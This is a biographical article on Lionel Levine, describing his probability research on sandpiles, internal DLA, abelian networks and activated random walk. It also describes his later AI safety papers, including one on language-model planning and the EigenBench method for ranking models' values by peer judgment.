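# Lionel Levine: from sandpiles and probability to AI safety

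## Education and academic posts

Lionel Levine is a mathematician at Cornell University who works in probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging discrete objects). Levine is known mainly for theorems about growth models and sandpiles, in which particles or grains follow a simple rule on a grid and form large, orderly shapes. Since about 2023 Levine has also worked on AI safety, the study of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Part of that work is on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value.

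One reason Levine has given for an interest in AI safety concerns teaching. In the talk *Math (education) for AI safety* (2023), Levine argued that many current mathematics majors will become AI engineers, so their teachers should help them think about the ethics of what they will build. A year later, at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, Levine asked in *Math for AI Safety* (2024) what mathematicians could contribute. That talk dealt with language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and which companies use to build chat assistants. Levine illustrated what the models could and could not do with a problem from Levine's own research on Activated Random Walk, in which particles wander about, fall asleep and wake one another up.

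Most of Levine's career has been in mathematics rather than AI safety, and a few terms recur throughout it. The lattice is the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, which in the plane are the corners of the squares on graph paper. Mathematicians write it as Z^2 in the plane and Z^d in d dimensions. A random walk is a path that moves at each step to a neighbouring site chosen at random, so in the plane each of the four directions has probability one quarter. As the grid spacing shrinks to zero, the jagged outline that a lattice model produces may approach a smooth one. That limiting shape or pattern is the model's scaling limit.

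### Harvard and Berkeley

Levine received a bachelor's degree (A.B.) from Harvard in 2002. Their 30-page undergraduate thesis, which went online in September 2004, studied a growth model that the mathematician James Propp had defined in 2001. Propp's model is a deterministic version of internal diffusion-limited aggregation, or internal DLA, in which particles start at one site and walk at random until each reaches an empty site, where it stays. In Propp's version, each particle instead follows a rotor-router walk, in which every site sends its successive visitors to its neighbours in a fixed rotation. In simulations the occupied region was still very nearly a perfect disk, and nobody knew why. The thesis gave some constraints on the region's shape and some evidence for the disk, but no proof.

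Levine pursued the same question in graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, and received a PhD in the fall of 2007. The dissertation, *Limit Theorems for Internal Aggregation Models* (2007), shows that internal DLA, the rotor-router model and the divisible sandpile have the same scaling limit. In the divisible sandpile, a site keeps mass up to 1 and splits the excess equally among its neighbours. Yuval Peres, a probabilist, supervised the work and chaired the committee, whose other members were Lawrence C. Evans and Elchanan Mossel. Evans is an authority on partial differential equations, the field that supplied the dissertation's main technique. Levine described the common limit as the solution of a free boundary problem, an equation in which the edge of the region is one of the unknowns. The last chapter collects conjectures and open problems.

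In the dissertation's acknowledgements, Levine credits Propp with the introduction to the field and says that Peres's ideas coloured "my sense of what is important in mathematics". Levine also thanks Richard Liang, who taught Levine to write image files in the programming language C. This allowed Levine to write programs that drew many of the dissertation's figures, including pictures of a million particles. Levine thanks Anne Fey, Scott Sheffield and David Wilson, among others, for conversations, and all three later wrote papers with Levine.

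A Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation supported Levine during much of this period. The following year, the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM, 2008) named Levine a finalist for its Five-Year Fellowship, which went to Travis Schedler of the University of Chicago.

### MIT and Cornell

Levine was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by January 2011, according to the notice for their colloquium on 13 January, *Growth rates and explosions in sandpiles* (2011). The abstract opens with the question of how simple local interactions produce complex large-scale patterns, and Levine continued to describe their research in nearly those words for years. In a footnote to *Logarithmic Fluctuations for Internal DLA* (July 2011), Jerison, Levine and Sheffield acknowledge an NSF Postdoctoral Research Fellowship for Levine. Neither document gives the title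 or dates of the MIT post, which leaves a gap of a few years after Berkeley.

Early evidence of Levine at Cornell comes from a National Science Foundation grant to the university that began on 1 July 2012. The copy of the grant record on the website Grantome does not name the investigator, but it is very likely Levine, because the project report describes Levine's papers as the investigator's work. The grant's start date does not establish the year Levine arrived.

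Levine was an assistant professor at Cornell and then an associate professor, but the date of the promotion is unclear. Expertise Finder's *Lionel Levine, Cornell University*, an undated directory entry, lists the earlier rank. The Institute for Advanced Study's profile page, *Lionel Levine*, lists the later one with the year 2017 beside it. That could be the year of the promotion or just the year to which the information applies.

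### Grants, fellowships and editorial work

The 2012 grant was worth $133,805 and ran to the end of August 2014. It funded research on abelian networks, systems of many simple processors whose final output does not depend on the order in which the processors act. The standard example is the abelian sandpile, in which a site holding too many grains sends one to each neighbour, and the final state is the same whichever overfull site goes first. According to the National Science Foundation record, the project's practical question was what a network of computers can reliably do if each runs at a different and unpredictable speed.

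The grant summary lists a broad range of applications, including the brain, the economy, the internet and the design of road networks, but the results were theorems. With Benjamin Bond, Levine worked out which optimization problems abelian networks can solve and which finite networks always halt, whatever the input. Levine also described exactly the abelian sandpile's threshold state, which the system reaches when added grains bring it to the brink of instability.

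A second, larger grant of $499,964 ran from June 2015 to May 2020, and the National Science Foundation record for this one names Levine. The summary begins with landslides, earthquakes, wildfires and financial crises. Many models of such events have one regime in which activity eventually dies out and another in which it goes on forever, and a slow driving force pushes the system from the first towards the second. Levine proposed to use the new understanding of the sandpile's threshold state to locate this transition in a wider class of models, and to look for efficient algorithms that determine whether a given system will stabilize and how long it will take.

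The project was to consist of mathematical proof, aided by simulation. According to the summary, "A simulation reveals how a system behaves, but a proof reveals why." Some of the money was for giving young people heading for careers in science and technology a working knowledge of probability.

In 2014, between the two grants, Levine received a Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for early-career researchers. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation (2014) chose 126 fellows that year from universities in the United States and Canada. The 20 in mathematics included Levine and Charles Smart, who were then working together on sandpiles.

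Four years later Levine was one of 40 mathematicians named in the Simons Foundation's *2018 Simons Fellows in Mathematics and Theoretical Physics Announced* (2018). The fellowship extends an academic leave from one term to a full year so that the holder can do only research. In 2018–19 Levine was a von Neumann Fellow in the School of Mathematics at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. They apparently stayed the whole academic year, since the Institute marks members who come for a single term and Levine's entry has no such mark. The Charles Simonyi Endowment provided funding.

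The plan for the year had two parts. One was a theory of scaling limits for particle systems in which two or more scales of time and length interact, a natural continuation of the NSF project. The other was the study of proof systems and computational complexity, the theory of how much work a computation requires. This subject was further from Levine's earlier papers, though the work on abelian networks had already involved questions about computation.

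Levine was also one of 22 handling editors of *Combinatorial Theory* when it published its first issue in December 2021. According to the journal's *Editorial* (2021), almost all the editors of the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, which belongs to the commercial publisher Elsevier, resigned in 2020 to found a leading combinatorics journal owned by mathematicians. The new journal charges neither authors nor readers, and it hides the names of authors and referees from each other to reduce implicit bias in reviewing. The editorial does not list the people who resigned, so it does not establish whether Levine was among them or joined afterwards.

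### Collaborators

Levine has written most of their papers with other people, and has collaborated longest with Peres. Their collaboration began before Levine's doctorate, with a 2005 paper on the rotor-router model, and has produced at least ten papers. Most are about the limiting shapes of growth models and sandpiles, and some are about random walks and their deterministic counterparts. An American Mathematical Society programme lists the two as joint speakers when Peres was at Microsoft Research and Berkeley. In 2016 they finished a survey of the subject for the society's *Bulletin*.

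Levine began with a problem that Propp gave him, and Propp later became his co-author. Their joint papers cover rotor-router walks on general networks and competitive erosion, a model in which two kinds of particle compete for the same territory.

With Sheffield and David Jerison of MIT, Levine studied how far an internal DLA region departs from a perfect disk. Simulations in 1986 had suggested that the edge was extremely smooth, but no one proved this for more than two decades. Levine and his coauthors planned their answer as a three-part article. The first part covers the plane and the second covers higher dimensions, both at the scale of single lattice points. The third covers fluctuations averaged over long stretches of the boundary.

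In papers from 2012 and 2013, Levine, Wesley Pegden and Smart studied the abelian sandpile on the square grid. A large sandpile forms an intricate pattern, and they set out to explain what happens to it as the observer zooms out. The grid still influences the pattern at that distance, and the National Science Foundation report on Levine's first Cornell grant lists a precise way of measuring this influence among the project's results.

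Vittoria Silvestri, also a probabilist, has co-written papers with Levine since 2018. Their first was about how long the starting shape of internal DLA continues to affect it. The next two, in 2020 and 2023, were about Activated Random Walk, the model that Levine took to Cambridge in 2024 as a test case for language models.

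## Growth models and sandpiles

Most of Levine's work on large-scale patterns concerns four models. In each, a large pile starts at one site of the lattice and spreads by a rule that involves only a site and its nearest neighbours. Three produce a region that is very nearly a disk, which is surprising on a grid with only four directions. The fourth, the abelian sandpile, produces an intricate pattern whose outline does not look round in simulations.

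### The four rules

Internal DLA is the only random model of the four. Its particles start from the origin one at a time. Paul Meakin and John Deutch proposed the model in 1986 to describe processes such as electropolishing, in which an electric current smooths a metal surface. Persi Diaconis and William Fulton arrived at it independently in 1991 from a way of adding two overlapping sets of lattice points. Each site in the overlap starts with two particles, and one of them walks at random until it reaches an empty site. Diaconis and Fulton showed that the order in which these particles walk does not affect the probabilities of the final shapes.

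In rotor-router aggregation, every site holds an arrow, or rotor, that points north, east, south or west. When a particle is at a site, the site's rotor turns 90 degrees clockwise and the particle steps in the new direction. Each particle stops at the first empty site, and the rotors do not reset before the next particle starts. Vyatcheslav Priezzhev and other physicists studied this kind of walk in 1996, five years before Propp's growth model. Levine and Peres (2005) explain in *Spherical Asymptotics for the Rotor-Router Model in Z^d* that the rule is meant to make each site send roughly equal numbers of particles in the four directions, as a random walk does on average.

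The divisible sandpile starts with a quantity of mass rather than a number of particles. In each move, a site with mass greater than 1 keeps 1 and spreads the rest among its neighbours. The moves may go on forever, but the masses approach a limit as long as every site with excess mass eventually spreads it. In *Laplacian growth, sandpiles and scaling limits*, Levine and Peres (2016) compare this to pouring maple syrup over a waffle, where each square fills up and then spills into the squares beside it.

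The abelian sandpile has indivisible grains. On the square grid, a site with four or more grains topples, sending one to each neighbour. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld invented the model in 1987 as an example of self-organized criticality, in which a system moves to the brink of instability without anyone tuning it. In 1990 Deepak Dhar extended it to other networks and discovered that the order of the topplings does not affect the result.

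### Five particles at the origin

Starting with five units at the origin of Z^2, all three models produce the same plus shape. With five grains, the abelian sandpile topples once, leaving one grain at the origin and one on each neighbouring site. The divisible sandpile, started with mass 5, keeps 1 at the origin and divides the other 4 equally among the neighbours. In the rotor-router model with all rotors initially pointing north, the first particle stays at the origin and the next four go east, south, west and north.

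Internal DLA may or may not produce the plus. The first particle stays at the origin and the second certainly lands on one of the four arms. Suppose that k arms are full when the next particle starts, and let p be the probability that it stops on an empty arm. Its first step takes it to an empty arm with probability (4 − k)/4. With probability k/4 it steps onto a full arm instead. From there it returns to the origin with probability 1/4, and otherwise it stops at a site outside the plus. Therefore

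p = (4 − k)/4 + (k/4)(1/4)p, so p = 4(4 − k)/(16 − k).

For the third, fourth and fifth particles, k is 1, 2 and 3, which gives 4/5, 4/7 and 4/13. The product is 64/455, or about 14%.

The deterministic models soon diverge. With eight grains, the centre of the abelian sandpile topples twice and ends up empty, with two grains on each of its four neighbours, whereas eight particles in the rotor-router model must occupy eight different sites.

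### Why the order does not matter

Levine and Peres give a short proof of Dhar's discovery in their survey. In a legal list of topplings, every site has at least four grains when it topples. A stabilizing list leaves at most three grains at every site, but it may topple a site too early and give it a negative number of grains. The proof compares any legal list with any stabilizing list for the same starting pile. The first site on the legal list starts with at least four grains, so it must also appear on the stabilizing list, or it would still have too many at the end. After toppling that site and crossing that toppling off both lists, the same argument applies to the next site on the legal list. Every entry on the legal list therefore has a matching entry on the stabilizing list. If both lists are legal and stabilizing, each contains the other, so they topple every site equally often and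 reach the same final state.

The proof also shows that each site topples at least as many times in any stabilizing list as it does in legal toppling. Fey, Levine and Peres formulated this as the least action principle. Mathematicians call the number of legal topplings at each site the odometer. Let s(x) be the starting number of grains at x, and let w(x) be the number of times x topples. The net gain at x is Δw(x), the sum of w(y) − w(x) over the four neighbours y. The odometer is the smallest function w, with whole-number values of at least 0, for which s + Δw ≤ 3 everywhere.

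This turns a long process into a minimization problem. The divisible sandpile obeys a similar principle, but w can be any nonnegative real number instead of only a whole number, which makes the model much easier to analyse.

### Three models with round limits

Levine's undergraduate thesis showed that the rotor-router region formed by n particles in the plane contains a disk of radius proportional to n^(1/4). This bound was far too small to prove that the region approaches a disk, since a disk of n sites has a radius proportional to n^(1/2).

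Levine and Peres proved in 2005 that the rotor-router region, rescaled to a fixed volume, converges to a ball in every dimension. Their proof tracks the sum of the particles' squared distances from the origin. A random step increases a particle's squared distance by 1 on average, and the rotors balance the directions almost evenly, so the sum nearly equals the total number of steps. They bounded that number by a comparison with internal DLA, using the fact that, up to a small error, a random walk takes longest to leave a region of given size when the region is a ball. A ball also has the smallest possible sum of squared distances, so the rotor-router region must be close to a ball. However, the theorem controlled only volume, so it allowed holes and long tendrils if they made up a negligible share of the whole.

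In *Strong Spherical Asymptotics for Rotor-Router Aggregation and the Divisible Sandpile* (2007), Levine and Peres ruled out tendrils of that length and any holes far from the edge. Let r be the radius of a ball with volume n. The region contains every site within distance r − c log r of the origin and no site beyond r + c′r^(1−1/d) log r, where c and c′ depend only on the dimension d. In the plane, the outer error is at most of order √r log r. For the divisible sandpile, the error is at most a constant, however large the pile. In their 2016 survey, Levine and Peres reduced the outer error for the rotor-router model to order log r as well, and left open whether it is bounded by a constant.

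Lawler, Bramson and Griffeath had already shown in 1992 that internal DLA from one source converges to a ball, so three different rules had the same limit. In *Scaling Limits for Internal Aggregation Models with Multiple Sources* (2007), Levine and Peres proved that the three rules also share a limit for much more general starting arrangements, and described the common shape through an obstacle problem.

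The description starts from the divisible sandpile. Let u(x) be the total mass that leaves site x. Each site splits the mass it emits equally among its neighbours, so the average of u over the neighbours of x, minus u(x), equals the final mass at x minus the starting mass. The final mass is 1 within the filled region, but the region's edge is still unknown.

The solution is to construct a surface γ from the starting mass alone. At every site x, the average of γ over the neighbours minus γ(x) must equal the starting mass minus 1. Adding u gives a surface on or above γ, for which the same difference equals the final mass minus 1. This is never positive, so γ + u is nowhere lower than the average of its neighbours. It is the lowest surface with both properties. The survey compares γ to a table and γ + u to a tablecloth, and the sites that emit mass are those where the cloth lies strictly above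 the table. As the grid spacing shrinks, the condition on the cloth comes to treat all directions alike, which is why the shape shows no effect of the square grid.

Two equal piles give a less obvious example than a single one. Put them at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let a ≥ 1 be the radius of the disk that each pile would fill alone. The boundary of the combined region is

(x² + y²)² − 2a²(x² + y²) − 2(x² − y²) = 0.

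At a = 1 this is a pair of touching circles, and for large a it is nearly one circle. *Internal aggregation models with multiple sources and obstacle problems on Sierpinski gaskets* (2022) later extended the three-model theorem to a fractal made of nested triangles.

### How smooth is internal DLA?

A cluster can have a limiting shape and still have large bumps, as long as they grow more slowly than the radius. In 1995 Lawler proved that an internal DLA cluster of radius r deviates from its limiting shape by at most about r^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Meakin and Deutch's simulations had suggested something closer to log r. For a radius of one million, r^(1/3) is 100 and log r is about 14, ignoring constants.

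Two groups independently proved logarithmic bounds in 2010. In *From logarithmic to subdiffusive polynomial fluctuations for internal DLA*, Asselah and Gaudillière proved that the inner error is of order at most log r and the outer error of order at most (log r)² in two or more dimensions. Jerison and colleagues proved that both errors are of order at most log r in the plane. Both groups then improved the bound to √(log r) in three or more dimensions, Asselah and Gaudillière in *Sublogarithmic fluctuations for internal DLA* (2010). Jerison and his coauthors believed that log r in the plane and √(log r) in higher dimensions were the best possible orders.

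Their proof in the plane concerns early and late points, which are sites that the growing cluster reaches well before or well after a perfect disk would. For each site near the edge, they constructed a function that is large close to that site and almost everywhere equals the average of its neighbouring values. When a particle takes a random step, the expected change in such a function is zero, so the sum over all the particles behaves like winnings in a fair game, and very large swings are unlikely. They used this to show that an early point was probably preceded by a comparably late point, and a late point by one that was early by a larger margin. Repeating the argument would lead from a modest deviation to an enormous one, which a cruder estimate rules out.

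In the third part of their work, they found that inward and outward errors largely cancel. The error averaged over a fixed fraction of the boundary is only of constant order. In the limit, the random errors follow a variant of the Gaussian free field, a standard model of a random surface.

### The abelian sandpile and Apollonian circles

The same methods give much weaker results for the abelian sandpile. For n = πr² grains in the plane, Levine and Peres showed that the toppling reaches every site within about 0.58r of the origin and none beyond about 0.71r. These bounds improved on earlier ones but were compatible with either a disk or a polygon. At the time, nobody had proved that a limiting shape exists.

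Pegden and Smart (2011), in *Convergence of the Abelian sandpile*, proved that the rescaled sandpile converges, in the sense that the average number of grains in any fixed disk approaches a limit. They noted that no one had yet proved that the boundary is not a circle. In 2016, Levine and Peres wrote only that the sandpile appears to be non-circular. The limit's dependence on the grid is clearer, and it results from the whole-number condition in the least action principle.

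At large scales, the odometer looks like a smooth surface, and a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix describes how it curves near each point. In the divisible sandpile, the rule restricts only the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which stays the same when the plane rotates. In the abelian sandpile, the odometer takes whole-number values and leaves at most three grains per site, and only some matrices can describe the large-scale curvature of such a function. In *The Apollonian structure of integer superharmonic matrices*, Levine, Pegden and Smart (2013) determined exactly which matrices can do so on Z^2.

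Their answer uses an Apollonian circle packing. The packing starts with two parallel lines, which count as circles, and a circle that touches both. Whenever three circles all touch one another, the two circles that touch all three are added, and this process continues forever. The full pattern consists of copies of this strip side by side. A circle with centre (a, b) and radius r corresponds to the matrix with diagonal entries (r + 2 + a)/2 and (r + 2 − a)/2 and off-diagonal entry b/2. Apart from limiting cases, a matrix is possible exactly when it is no larger than one of these in the usual ordering of symmetric matrices.

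Each circle also gives a periodic pattern of grains with an average of 2 + r grains per site. The largest circles have radius 1 and correspond to solid areas of three grains. Smaller circles give more complicated patterns, built from a repeating tile whose area is 1/r. One of the authors' examples has a tile of area 153. The three larger circles that determine its circle have tiles of areas 76, 9 and 4, and the other circle touching those three has a tile of area 25. The areas satisfy the same rule as the circles:

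153 + 25 = 2(76 + 9 + 4).

The large tile consists of two copies of each of the three smaller ones, with an overlap of area 25. The paper builds all the patterns recursively in this way and says it can be viewed as a proof that an algorithm is correct.

A companion paper, *Apollonian structure in the Abelian sandpile* (Levine, Pegden and Smart, 2012), used this classification to explain the fractal picture. If three patches of the limiting sandpile touch one another at the corners of an acute triangle, and their matrices correspond to three touching circles, then the region between the patches must contain an infinite arrangement of smaller curved triangles, each with a constant average number of grains. Every curved triangle covers exactly 4/7 of the area of the straight-sided triangle with the same corners.

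This is a strong result, but it assumes that the three patches exist. The authors saw such triples almost everywhere in simulations, and they called their work a partial explanation because a full one would require understanding the sandpile's overall geometry. In *Stability of patterns in the Abelian sandpile* (2017), Pegden and Smart proved that the patterns are stable. They also proved that the predicted patterns appear in a case where they could compute the limit explicitly, a sandpile on a square.

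### Abelian networks

Sandpiles and rotor-routers are abelian networks, the subject of Levine's first Cornell grant. Bond and Levine (2013) set out the general theory in *Abelian networks I. Foundations and examples*, starting from Dhar's idea of abelian distributed processors. Each vertex of a network has a simple processor with an internal state. The processor receives messages, called letters, and each letter can change its state and make it send letters to its neighbours. If two letters arrive in the opposite order, the processor must still end in the same state and send the same letters, though perhaps in a different sequence.

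A sandpile site is a processor that counts to four and then sends a grain to each neighbour. A rotor-router site is a processor whose state is the direction of its arrow. The condition applies to each processor separately, but it guarantees that the network's result does not depend on the order in which the processors act.

The least action principle also holds for abelian networks. In *Abelian networks III. The critical group* (2014), a run is legal if no processor handles a letter before it arrives, and complete if it leaves no letters waiting. No legal run handles more letters of any kind than a complete run does. Bond and Levine used this to show that a suitable network finds the smallest list u of whole numbers with F(u) ≤ u, if one exists, when F is a function that turns such lists into lists of the same length and never decreases when its inputs increase.

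*Abelian networks IV. Dynamics of nonhalting networks* (2018), which Levine wrote with Swee Hong Chan, is about networks that run forever. Levine has apparently kept working on related questions, since *Stabilization of stochastic networks in Markovian environment* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Robin Kaiser, Levine and Ecaterina Sava-Huss.

### Activated random walk

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld had hoped that sandpiles would explain why so many natural systems seem to be near a critical point. Physicists later proposed testing this explanation by comparing two experiments. In the first, someone adds grains slowly to a finite box, and grains that cross the edge disappear. The average number of grains per site settles at some value. In the second, the grid is infinite and no grains disappear, and activity never stops if the density is above a critical value. The density conjecture is that these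 two values are equal.

In a large box on the square grid, the driven abelian sandpile settles at exactly 17/8 grains per site. Several groups proved this value, and Levine and Peres also related it to a random walk that erases its own loops. According to *Activated random walk exhibits self-organized criticality* (2026), the sandpile's critical density differs from this value.

Activated random walk is a more promising model. Its particles fall asleep at a fixed rate, and a particle can stay asleep only if it is alone on its site. In 2023 Levine and Silvestri set out a series of connected conjectures about universality in this model, the idea that the critical state does not depend on details such as how particles enter the system. *Probability Surveys* published the conjectures in 2024.

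One of them is the hockey-stick conjecture. Suppose we add particles to an empty box and plot the density that remains against the number added. At first almost none escape, so the graph rises in a straight line. According to the conjecture, the graph turns flat once it reaches the critical density, with no overshoot or gradual approach.

The first proofs appeared within about a year. In *The density conjecture for activated random walk* (2024), Hoffman, Johnson and Junge proved the density conjecture on a line of sites, the first proof for any model. They also showed that two other natural versions of the process have the same critical value. Later that year, in *The hockey-stick conjecture for activated random walk*, they proved the hockey-stick conjecture on an interval.

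Nicolas Forien gave another proof of the density conjecture in *A new proof of superadditivity and of the density conjecture* (2025). He also describes a stronger result by Hoffman, Johnson, Junge and Josh Meisel, which says that when the density of added particles reaches its critical value, the whole arrangement of sleeping particles, not just their number, abruptly comes close to its long-run distribution.

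In 2026, *Scaling limit and density conjecture for activated random walk* treated the complete graph, in which every site is a neighbour of every other. A month later, *Activated random walk exhibits self-organized criticality* combined proofs of three properties on the line: the model approaches its long-run state quickly, its avalanche sizes follow a power law, and the two densities agree. These proofs do not cover the square grid, where Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld began.

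## The turn to AI safety and the research on language models

Levine had already sought money for research on AI alignment by the time he and Silvestri set out their conjectures about activated random walk in 2023. The earliest dated evidence is a June 2022 update from the Future Fund, which belonged to the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The update listed a $1.5 million grant to Cornell for Levine, students and collaborators to work on alignment theory (Future Fund, 2022). Applicants had three weeks from 28 February 2022 to apply, so Levine probably had a proposal ready by late March.

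The sum was more than twice Levine's two National Science Foundation grants combined, and the fund accepted only 69 of more than 1,700 applications in that round. But FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and it is unclear how much of the money reached Cornell.

It is also unclear why Levine made the change. Levine does not seem to have published a personal account of it, and the reasons given in their 2026 survey apply to mathematicians in general.

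Levine gave the talk on teaching to an online seminar on 5 December 2023. In the abstract, Levine wrote that technological progress may be inevitable but is "path-dependent", because individual people's choices affect which technologies a civilization ends up with. Levine planned to run the session as a debate and mostly supply the questions. Levine gave the Newton Institute talk on 31 October 2024. In its abstract, Levine also offered to point out lines of research that could make later AI systems serve people's interests.

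Levine has also taught a course at Cornell called Mathematics for AI Safety. The year is uncertain, but lecture notes existed by the fall of 2026. Yevgeny Liokumovich teaches a 2026 graduate course of the same name at the Fields Institute in Toronto, and its page lists Levine's notes with those from similar courses by Roger Grosse at Toronto and Boaz Barak at Harvard.

A second funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of $342,645 to Cornell for Levine's research on AI alignment and safety. The date of this grant is uncertain too. Open Philanthropy funded part of the work on EigenBench, Levine's main paper on language models, which first appeared in September 2025.

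Levine continued his mathematical research in these years, as seen in the 2023 conjectures and the 2026 paper with Kaiser and Sava-Huss. The bibliography site CSAuthors also lists a January 2025 paper on chip-firing, another name for sandpile dynamics, but this is weaker evidence because Levine and two co-authors had a first version by 2020.

### Planning ahead and contradictory beliefs

Levine's first paper on language models was *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), written with Wilson Wu and John X. Morris. Language models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. While processing one token, a model computes internal features that it can reuse at later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine proposed two explanations for why these features are useful later. Under the pre-caching explanation, the model computes features for use at later tokens, even though they do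 not help predict the next one. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

To separate the two, they trained models "myopically". Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each position according to its effect on all later predictions. Myopic training counts only the effect on the next token, so it doesn't reward preparation for later ones. If a myopic model predicts text nearly as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching cannot matter much. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task that rewarded preparation. On natural language, the results mostly favoured breadcrumbs, but pre-caching increased with model size.

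Later evidence fits that trend. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, it often represents candidate rhyme words, such as "rabbit", before it begins the second line. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line with a different ending. This is a clear case of planning, but it is consistent with the 2024 result, which concerned how much preparation helps predict ordinary text on average.

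The other 2024 paper, *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* by Rowan Hess and Levine, is closer to Levine's background in probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. These add up to 1.1, so no probability distribution agrees with both. Hess and Levine measure the contradiction by the distance from the forecaster's estimates to the nearest consistent set of estimates, which here gives rain a probability of about 0.55. Contradictions are much harder to see when there are many overlapping events. Hess and Levine also describe the geometry of the consistent sets. The paper's two applications are working out what language models believe and merging the forecasts of several experts.

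Levine's CSAuthors listing also includes *FrontierMath* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but does not specify what Levine contributed.

### How EigenBench works

Scoring a language model for kindness is much harder than scoring it for mathematics, because there is no answer key and people may disagree about whether a response is kind or fawning. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), by a Cornell group that includes Levine, proposed having language models judge one another and then combining their judgments. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026.

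The method starts with a group of models, a set of scenarios and a constitution, a written list of criteria. The constitution for kindness has eight criteria, including a preference for the answer that seems to come from "actual caring rather than performative concern". Two models answer a scenario without being shown the constitution or told that their answers will be judged. A third model acts as the judge, without being told which models wrote the answers. It comments on each answer separately, then picks one or declares a tie.

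In an example from their conference slides, Chang and colleagues use the question of how humans will become extinct as the scenario. DeepSeek v3 joked that people would trip over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse. Grok 4 replied that extinction was not inevitable. Claude 4 Sonnet, the judge, chose Grok's answer and objected to DeepSeek's mockery.

Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. In a test without the separate comments, Claude 3 Haiku chose the second answer in both orders for 40% of pairs, so swapping the answers reversed its verdict. The comments reduced this to 26%. EigenBench therefore shows the judge every pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as a tie.

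The next step turns these verdicts into numbers. Each judge i gets a list of numbers u_i, its "lens", which describes how much it cares about different aspects of the constitution. Each model j gets a list v_j, its "disposition", which describes how strongly its answers show those aspects. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives u_i · v_j, and the strength of model j in the eyes of judge i is s_ij = exp(u_i · v_j). Leaving ties aside, the judge prefers j to k with probability

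s_ij / (s_ij + s_ik).

A computer finds the lenses and dispositions that make the recorded verdicts most likely. The trust T_ij is the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of the group. Without ties, T_ij is the strength s_ij divided by the sum of judge i's strengths for all the models. The full formula has an extra term for ties. Each row of the matrix T adds up to 1.

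A plain average of the rows would give every judge the same say. EigenBench instead gives more weight to judges that score well themselves, so the scores t must satisfy

t = tT.

Each score depends on the others, but exactly one solution has entries that add up to 1. For example, if two models have a trust matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the first model's score satisfies t₁ = 0.7t₁ + 0.4t₂. So 0.3t₁ = 0.4t₂ and t = (4/7, 3/7), or about (0.571, 0.429). The plain column averages are 0.55 and 0.45.

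The computer repeats the calculation, starting with equal weights. The first round gives the plain averages. The second uses those averages as the weights and gives 0.565 and 0.435, and further rounds approach 4/7 and 3/7. For readability, the authors convert the results to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, with 1500 for a model that has an equal share. The models in the example would get 1523 and 1473, compared with 1517 and 1482 from the plain averages.

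One can also interpret t probabilistically. Suppose that one model serves as judge and chooses the model with the best answer as its successor, which then does the same. This is a random walk among the models, and t_j is the proportion of time that model j spends as judge. The idea comes from Scott Aaronson's blog post on "eigenmorality", which drew on methods for ranking web pages by the links between them.

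### Eight models and three constitutions

The main test covered eight models from 2025 and three constitutions, for universal kindness, conservatism and deep ecology (a philosophy that values nature for its own sake). For each constitution, the researchers collected about 30,000 comparisons across 1,000 scenarios, all questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They also asked each model to rate itself from 1 to 7 on the same criteria.

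| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology | Own rating for kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 | 7.00 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 | 7.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 | 6.13 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 | 6.88 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 | 6.50 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 | 6.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 | 6.50 |

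The models' ranking changes a lot from one constitution to another, so the method measures more than general ability. The models' self-ratings predicted these rankings poorly. Grok 4 gave itself the maximum score for kindness but ranked sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score and ranked third.

A model's character also depends on its instructions. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave five models five personas each: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the kindness scores and the underlying model for 21%. The researchers concluded that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems right, but the percentages depend heavily on the choice of personas. If the five had been more alike, the model would have accounted for a larger share. The 79% also includes differences in how strongly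 a persona affects each model.

The most practical result concerns character training, in which developers train a model to follow a constitution. Llama 3.1 8b, a small model, scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving, the lowest of the six models in that group. A version trained on that constitution scored 1573, and a version given the constitution only in its prompt scored 1579. Developers could therefore use EigenBench to check whether such training has had an effect. These scores also suggest that a prompt would have worked just as well, at least on these scenarios.

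### Checks against people and exam answers

A consensus among language models might only reflect their shared tastes, so the researchers compared it with human judgment. Seven people, including some of the researchers, judged answers from the eight models on the kindness criteria. Each read about 50 scenarios and gave about 400 verdicts. The researchers calculated how each person distributed trust among the models, and measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in their trust in each model.

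The average distance was 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, and the paper concluded that models approximate human judgments about as well as people approximate one another's. But the first average includes the distance from each person to themself, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros, it rises to about 0.366, so the models were closer to the people, on average, than the people were to one another.

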